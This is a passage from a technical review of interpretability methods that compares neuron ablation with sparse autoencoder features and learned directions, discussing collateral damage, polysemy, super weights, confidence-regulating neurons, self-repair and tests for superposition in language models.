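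The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 of them is about one in 2,300. The gain from RelP shows that a neuron baseline can look poor because of how the experimenter picks the neurons.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues changed the activations of neurons instead of just counting neurons. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially relevant. When they suppressed the neurons related to Texas, the model answered with the capital of a different state. In another test, they multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by various factors between 0 and 2, which changed the top answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas") in most of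 the 50 questions.

These changes are quite specific, since the wrong answers still relate to the question. But Arora and colleagues selected the neurons for their strong effects and clear descriptions, and they measured the results on the same kind of question. A test of collateral damage would also check, for instance, whether changing the layer-23 neuron affects the model's knowledge of other countries' capitals, or its use of the word "is" in unrelated text.

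### Changing a city's country but not its continent

A test based on RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, includes a check for side effects. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tried to change the country that GPT-2 small assigns to a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. They used interchange interventions, for example replacing part of the residual stream for Toronto with its value for Tokyo. If the replaced part contains only the country, the model should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

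The experimenter has to decide which units to replace. Chaudhary and Geiger let training decide, using a learned mask that gives every unit a number s between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − s) × value for Toronto + s × value for Tokyo

Training adjusts these numbers so that the model gives the intended answers about both country and continent, and gradually pushes each s to 0 or 1. The trained mask copies some units from the Tokyo run and leaves the others unchanged. The number of replaced units can vary, which avoids the main problem with the neuron test in SHIFT.

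They applied this method to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream and to the features of four SAEs. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions as well as the mask. DAS multiplies the vector h by an orthogonal matrix R, replaces some entries of Rh and rotates the result back. Training adjusts R so that the replaced entries contain the chosen attribute and as little else as possible. These directions are supervised because DAS learns them from examples of the task. The table shows the results in layer 1. Each score is the average of the two accuracies before it.

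| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Continent changed | Country kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71 | 48% | 97% | 72 |
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94 | 94% | 99% | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73 | 49% | 97% | 73 |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43 | 37% | 52% | 45 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 84% | 24% | 54 | 24% | 81% | 52 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 86% | 33% | 59 | 32% | 82% | 57 |

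In layer 5, the scores were 72 to 73 for hidden coordinates, 94 to 96 for DAS, 70 for the OpenAI SAE and 39 to 64 for the others. The supervised DAS directions beat the hidden coordinates by more than 20 points, while the best SAE scored about the same as the coordinates.

The separate accuracies suggest that the coordinates hardly isolated either attribute, despite the score of 72. The mask replaced 89% of the coordinates to change the country, which is close to copying the whole vector, but only 12% to change the continent. In both tests, the model gave the intended country almost every time and the intended continent about half the time. Some of those continents were correct because the two cities were on the same continent, so the answer was the same before and after the change. If 45% of the pairs shared a continent, replacing every coordinate in the country test and none in the continent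 test would score about 72. The best SAE shows almost the same pattern.

DAS did well on both attributes, so there are directions that separate them, but each attribute involves many directions. DAS replaced about 76% of the rotated dimensions (roughly 580) to change the country and about 21% (roughly 160) to change the continent. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the coordinates are polysemantic and that separating the two attributes requires a rotation.

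The advantage of DAS shows that country and continent don't line up with hidden coordinates. It doesn't show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, because damage that a rotation can fix can occur without superposition, as the example of two features at 45 degrees to their neurons showed.

The small dataset may also have raised DAS's score. Chaudhary and Geiger used 40 cities and split the pairs of cities at random, so most cities probably appeared in both the training and the test pairs. Training used about 1,120 pairs for each attribute to fit an orthogonal matrix with about 294,000 free parameters, whereas the coordinate mask has 768. A test on cities absent from the training pairs would show how much of the separation generalizes.

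The SAEs had a different handicap: their reconstructions lose information. In layer 1, replacing the activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction was enough to leave GPT-2 with only about half of its correct answers about these cities. With the OpenAI SAE, it kept 95%. Some of the low scores therefore reflect reconstruction error rather than a failure to separate country from continent. SHIFT avoids this problem by adding the reconstruction error back to the activation. But lost information cannot fully explain the low scores. In layer 5, one Apollo SAE preserved 84% of the answers about countries, yet it scored only 44 when the target was the country.

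DAS learns directions for a specific task, using thousands of corrections about countries and continents. An SAE learns a general-purpose dictionary from ordinary text and isn't trained to give each of these attributes its own features. When an SAE fails, the right direction may therefore still exist, as it evidently did here.

### Neurons and SAE features in an image model

SAE features did better than hidden coordinates in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried to remove misleading information from two tasks. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, CLIP had to identify gender without relying on blond hair. In Waterbirds, it had to tell water birds from land birds without relying on the background.

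For each layer, they selected every SAE feature whose average activation on images with the misleading property exceeded its average on the other images by a threshold, which they chose on separate images. They then set the selected features to zero. They applied the same procedure to the model's original coordinates, so in both cases they could remove as many units as needed and used the same information about labels. The table gives the result for the layer with the highest worst-group accuracy.

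| Task | Measure | Unmodified model | Coordinates removed | SAE features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Overall accuracy | 92.78% | 92.78% | 93.61% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 77.78% | 78.89% | 81.11% |
| Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | 68.81% | 68.81% | 71.95% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 22.43% | 22.43% | 24.61% |

Removing coordinates rarely changed anything, and on Waterbirds it had no effect on either measure in any of the 12 layers. As in SHIFT, coordinates did worse because they offered no useful way to remove the target, not because removing them did great damage elsewhere. The selection rule encouraged this outcome because it favored thresholds that improved both overall and worst-group accuracy. If removing any set of coordinates did some harm, the rule could select a threshold that removed few or none.

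Joseph and colleagues achieved larger gains for the worst group when they accepted some collateral damage. When they allowed losses of up to 4% in the other groups, removing SAE features raised the worst group's accuracy to 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

The gains under the stricter rule are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, which would mean that the SAE features led to six more correct classifications and the coordinates to two more. Joseph and colleagues also reported the best of several SAEs for each layer, while the model has only one set of coordinates. The SAE features did improve worst-group accuracy in every layer on CelebA, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

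In a separate experiment, Joseph and colleagues measured how many of 5,000 concepts they could make CLIP favour by turning up one unit at a time. In the last layer, they could do this for about 550 concepts using a quarter of the SAE features, and for about 50 using a quarter of the coordinates. But a quarter of the features is about 12,300 units, while a quarter of the coordinates is 192, so the coordinates covered almost six times as many concepts per unit. The SAE's advantage here is that it can control more concepts in total, not that a typical feature is more reliable. They found that similar proportions of features and coordinates, about 10% to 15%, had a concentrated effect on the output.

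The selection method may have limited the results for both neurons and feature directions, since selective units can have little influence on the output, as the speckle-selective neurons did. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found the same problem with SAE features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature ranked first by statistical association with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

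Guo and colleagues recommend choosing features by their estimated effect on the output. If a feature has activation z and direction d, zeroing it changes the output by approximately

−z (d · g)

where g is the gradient, which describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation vector. Among ablations that had any effect, this estimate correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, which uses only the association between activations and outputs, were right in 17% to 35%. Choosing features by their estimated effect also produced larger changes on new prompts. A matched test should therefore use the same effect-based method to choose neurons and SAE features, as otherwise it may compare two selection methods instead of two kinds of unit.

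### The size of the change

An experimenter can match interventions by how far they move the activation vector rather than by the number of units. This measures how much a change of a given size affects the target. The effects on the target may still be unequal, so this test can give different results from one that matches those effects.

In the layer with 1,000 features in 100 neurons, suppose that only the target feature is active, with strength 1 and entries of ±½ on four neurons. Zeroing one of those neurons moves the activation vector by ½ and removes a quarter of the target. Moving the vector by ½ along the target's direction removes half of it. By the earlier calculation, zeroing the neuron does about ten features' worth of collateral damage, while halving the component along the direction does about five. Editing the direction therefore removes twice as much of the target with half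 the collateral damage when the two edits are the same size, and does a quarter of the damage when they remove the same amount of the target.

The experimenter also has to match the layers where the interventions act. An intervention spread evenly over 40 layers makes only a small change in each, so it may look inefficient next to one that makes the same total change in a single layer. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that this can reverse a comparison. In Gemma 2 9B, SAE features seemed more efficient than a direction calculated from the difference between two averages, but the direction did better at every size once it acted in the same layer as the SAE. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the SAE features had a large advantage, but only over a direction that acted in all layers.

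## Other causes of damage from neuron interventions

A matched test can show that ablating neurons does more collateral damage than ablating a feature direction, but it can't show why. Superposition explains the damage only if the neurons carried parts of several distinct features and the layer had too few dimensions to keep those features apart. Other mechanisms can produce similar damage, and some can hide it.

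### One word with several meanings

A neuron that is active both for a bank that lends money and for the bank of a river seems to carry two unrelated features. It may carry only one, the word itself. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. They took 407 English words with several meanings and compared MLP activations at those words in four kinds of sentence pair:

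| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as lender in both | "bank" as lender, "bank" of a river |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

Ait Hou and Hwa found that activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings, such as "bank", than for synonyms, which suggests that neurons don't mainly represent meaning. This held in all nine models they tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. In GPT-2 the gap narrowed in later layers, as one would expect if the model works out a word's meaning gradually.

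Shared words explain only some of the neurons that look polysemantic. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score to account for word form, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic. The average across layers was 10.4%. Ait Hou and Hwa consider these figures lower bounds because the correction covered only 50 neurons per word.

They also tested whether the distinction matters for ablation. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for two meanings of a word differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if it was fairly active but the averages differed by less than half a standard deviation. For 53 words, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons of each kind with their averages and measured the change in GPT-2's perplexity on sentences with each meaning.

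| Neurons ablated | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B | Specificity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |

On average, ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. This ratio is fragile because ablating random neurons changed perplexity for meaning A by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from ablating the neurons selective for A. Only the result for meaning B is clearly distinguishable from noise. Ablating the sense-blind neurons did little collateral damage because it barely affected either meaning.

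Editing could be more sensitive than ablation to word forms shared between meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME to change a prediction for one meaning of a word and scored how well the edit preserved the other meaning. Ordinary ROME scored 0.519 for selectivity. Confining the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the score to 0.540, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.002), while confining it to sense-blind neurons lowered it to 0.512. Either shared word forms cause little of ROME's damage to other meanings, or sorting neurons this way catches only part of that damage.

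SAEs do not remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active for these words responded to both meanings, and in GPT-2 the share was nearly the same for an SAE with four times as many features. One such feature was active for 232 different words and on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but a feature active on nearly half of all inputs can hardly identify a word and more likely has some general function.

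### Redundancy and unnatural activations

Ablation can also leave its target unaffected at first, then break everything at once as the experimenter removes more units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) saw this in a multilingual version of BERT, as reported in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They use "neurons" to mean the 768 hidden coordinates in each layer. For words with a grammatical attribute such as tense or gender, they ranked the coordinates by how closely each tracked the attribute, then zeroed more and more of them, starting with the highest-ranked.

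In most cases, zeroing about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the output. The model's input included the word it had to predict, which probably made the task easy even with part of the vector missing. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" or "if". After 600 to 700 coordinates were zeroed, it mostly produced stray punctuation. It rarely produced the same word in a different form, which is what successfully removing tense or gender should yield.

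The top-ranked coordinates did matter, as Antverg and Belinkov showed by shifting them instead of zeroing them. To change a word from masculine to feminine, they replaced each selected coordinate hᵢ with

hᵢ + αᵢ(average for feminine words − average for masculine words)

where αᵢ was largest for the coordinates at the top of the ranking. They compared the two interventions on the same 50 coordinates in layer 2, for gender in Spanish. Zeroing them caused errors on 1% of words, while shifting them caused errors on 49%. On 37% of words the model gave the right word in the wrong gender, so the intervention hit its target. The other 12% were collateral damage, about a quarter of all the errors.

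Shared features may have caused some of that 12%, but the size of the shift may have contributed too. The multiplier αᵢ went up to 8, which pushes a coordinate far beyond its usual values. In the tuning runs, larger multipliers produced more of the intended changes but also widened the gap between intended changes and total errors.

Zeroing a unit can be just as unnatural, even though zero sounds neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposed a scale for this. They gave models pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner. Replacing a with v then amounts to a dose of

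λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about which statement is true, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement.

If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, its neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero is meant to delete its signal. On the true statement, however, zero gives a dose of −2, so the neuron signals "false" twice as strongly as it does on the false statement. On the false statement, zero gives a dose of 2, which doubles the correct signal. Mean ablation is better on average because the mean of a balanced dataset lies close to the midpoint, but it still gives large doses on pairs of statements for which the neuron's activations hardly differ.

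Li and Janson described this kind of damage as spoofing, and it can affect any later computation that uses the neuron's activation. An experimenter can check for it by replacing the activation with several values inside its natural range. If the damage appears only outside that range, the replacement value is a more likely cause than superposition.

### Components that the whole model needs

Some weights matter to everything a model does. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found a few by looking for the weights behind unusually large activations, and named them super weights. Most super weights are in the matrix that turns neuron activations into the MLP's output, where each weight links one neuron to one hidden coordinate. Removing one of these weights is therefore a smaller change than ablating the neuron. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin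 and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal test on five models, measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
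| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Superposition poorly explains a collapse like this, since the average neuron in a layer of n neurons carries only 1/n of each feature. The affected activations also depend little on the text's topic. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Llama 2 7B collapsed suddenly when Pochinkov and Schoots deleted a second batch of neurons, which looks more like the loss of a component of this kind than the sum of many small losses.

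In five other models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. However, they did not look for activation spikes in those models, so the result shows only that a weight's size is a bad guide to whether it is critical.

Changing critical weights can be as harmful as deleting them. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix instead raised it to 64.2%, although they ran that control only once. An edit to a fact could therefore damage unrelated abilities just by altering one of these critical weights.

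Other neurons affect all text more gently, by adjusting how confident the model is. Before a language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer that work through this step. Their output vectors are long but have almost no direct effect on the logits. When such a neuron becomes more active, the stream gets larger, so the division shrinks everything else in it and all the logits move closer together. If only two tokens are candidates and their logits differ by 4, the model gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 98.2%. Shrinking all the logits by a tenth lowers that probability to 97.3% without changing the order of the tokens.

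To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of single neurons in GPT-2 small with their averages, once normally and once with the divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two effects on loss did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much or nearly all of the effect. They found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B too. They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves predictions towards or away from tokens that are common in text generally.

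Ablating a neuron of either kind would change the loss on text about any subject, and a test based on KL divergence would show collateral damage everywhere. For entropy neurons, comparing the most likely tokens before and after ablation would show almost no damage. Using both measures, as recent work on edit locality recommends, therefore helps distinguish a change in confidence from the loss of many features.

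### Compensation by later layers

Later parts of a model can make up for what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the models had not learned to compensate from losing units during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced with its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later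 layers, on ordinary text and in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the replacement.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the same division step that entropy neurons use. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the correct token's logit changes by

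(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose that the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, although no later component has responded to it. Zero ablation can exaggerate this effect because it often changes the stream's size greatly. The rescaling also applies to all other tokens, so it can slightly change predictions that never depended on the head.

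Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the remaining compensation also comes from neurons behaving as usual rather than reacting to damage. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons per model accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Some later neurons, which they call counterweights, push against this verdict even when nobody has intervened. For example, if the main neuron adds 3 to the score for "true", a counterweight might respond by subtracting 1. If an experimenter removes the main neuron's signal, the counterweight stops subtracting, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The smaller drop can look like a response to damage, even though the counterweight follows the same rule with or without the intervention.

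Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea by varying the dose in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Of 81 later units, including MLP neurons and directions in attention and MLP outputs, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. A component that switched on only after serious damage would have shown a sudden change. The high proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the units were chosen for promoting or suppressing words about truth, and the evidence comes mainly from this one task. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling, far less than the share Rushing and Nanda found for attention heads.

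Later layers may compensate more for the loss of some features than others, which can distort measurements of collateral damage. For example, if ablating a neuron removes half of feature A and half of feature B, and later layers restore four-fifths of the loss to A but only one-fifth of the loss to B, the final losses are 10% and 40%. The ablation then looks imprecise if A was the target and fairly precise if B was, but neither result reflects how the neuron divided its activity between the two features.

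### Shared neurons in a layer with room to spare

Features can share a neuron by accident. Lecomte and colleagues studied small models with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, random starting weights could still draw several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations could keep them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the mathematical result that a constant fraction of these early collisions can result in polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features.

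Such collisions would be common. If each of 1,000 features starts out closest to a random one of 1,000 neurons, about 63% of the features share their neuron with at least one other. With 10,000 neurons, about 10% do. Some of these features would separate during training, but ablating a neuron would damage all the features that still shared it.

Direction ablation would not help here, because two features on the same neuron's axis have either the same direction or opposite ones. Removing one direction therefore removes both features, as with the opposite pairs in the toy networks. An experimenter might take this as proof that the layer had run out of dimensions, even though thousands of neurons were free. According to Shi and colleagues, establishing that a layer holds more features than it has room for requires showing that a decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions, so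 listing what each neuron responds to is not enough.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes another way for neurons to become polysemantic, in which the network spreads each feature over several neurons. The features' directions can still be at right angles to each other, as in the example of two features at 45 degrees to their neurons.

### Damage in proportion to overlap

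If the damage occurs because features share the neuron, zeroing it should damage each feature in proportion to the square of the neuron's entry in that feature's direction. An experimenter could test this by estimating the directions of many features, including rare ones unrelated to the target, then ablating the neuron and measuring each feature's loss on text where that feature is active. If the cause were the loss of a super weight, features would be harmed whether or not they overlapped with the neuron. If it were shared word form, the damage would be limited to text containing the word. Compensation by later layers would obscure the relationship, so the experimenter should also measure the features immediately after the ablated layer.

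Weight edits provide a further check. If shared features cause the damage, the side effects of an edit should scale with the entry itself, rather than with its square as in ablation. A cause unrelated to shared features would be unlikely to produce both patterns.

Even this pattern would not prove superposition, because it also appears when orthogonal features lie at an angle to the neurons. To show superposition, the total loss across features has to exceed one whole feature for at least some neurons. Calculating that total from SAE features would assume superposition. An SAE with 32,768 unit-length directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream gives an average predicted total of about 43 per coordinate, whatever the model represents. The losses have to be measured instead, with near-duplicate SAE features counted once.

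In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) ran part of such a test on Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They measured the overlap between pairs of SAE features with different meanings, intervened on one feature of each pair, and recorded how far the model's predictions moved towards the other feature. The shift was larger for pairs with more overlap, even after they controlled for similarity in meaning. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M.

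Some of these pairs may have had a real connection that the measure of meaning did not detect. Gong and colleagues used two language models to look for subtler associations between overlapping features, and at least one found a plausible link in 27.7% of pairs. They also matched each high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair that was equally similar in meaning and prompted a model to pick the more closely related pair. It picked the high-overlap pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shared content could therefore explain part of the result, though probably not most of it.

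Gong and colleagues also counted how many distinct features each neuron was strongly connected to, after merging features with similar meanings. Silencing a neuron generally changed the output more if it had more connections, but silencing neurons connected to over 500 features had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer connections. If losses added up, silencing these highly connected neurons should have had the largest effect. Their activations may usually be close to zero, or later layers may compensate for their loss. The study did not compare each feature's loss with its own overlap with the silenced neuron, so its results do not distinguish between these possibilities.
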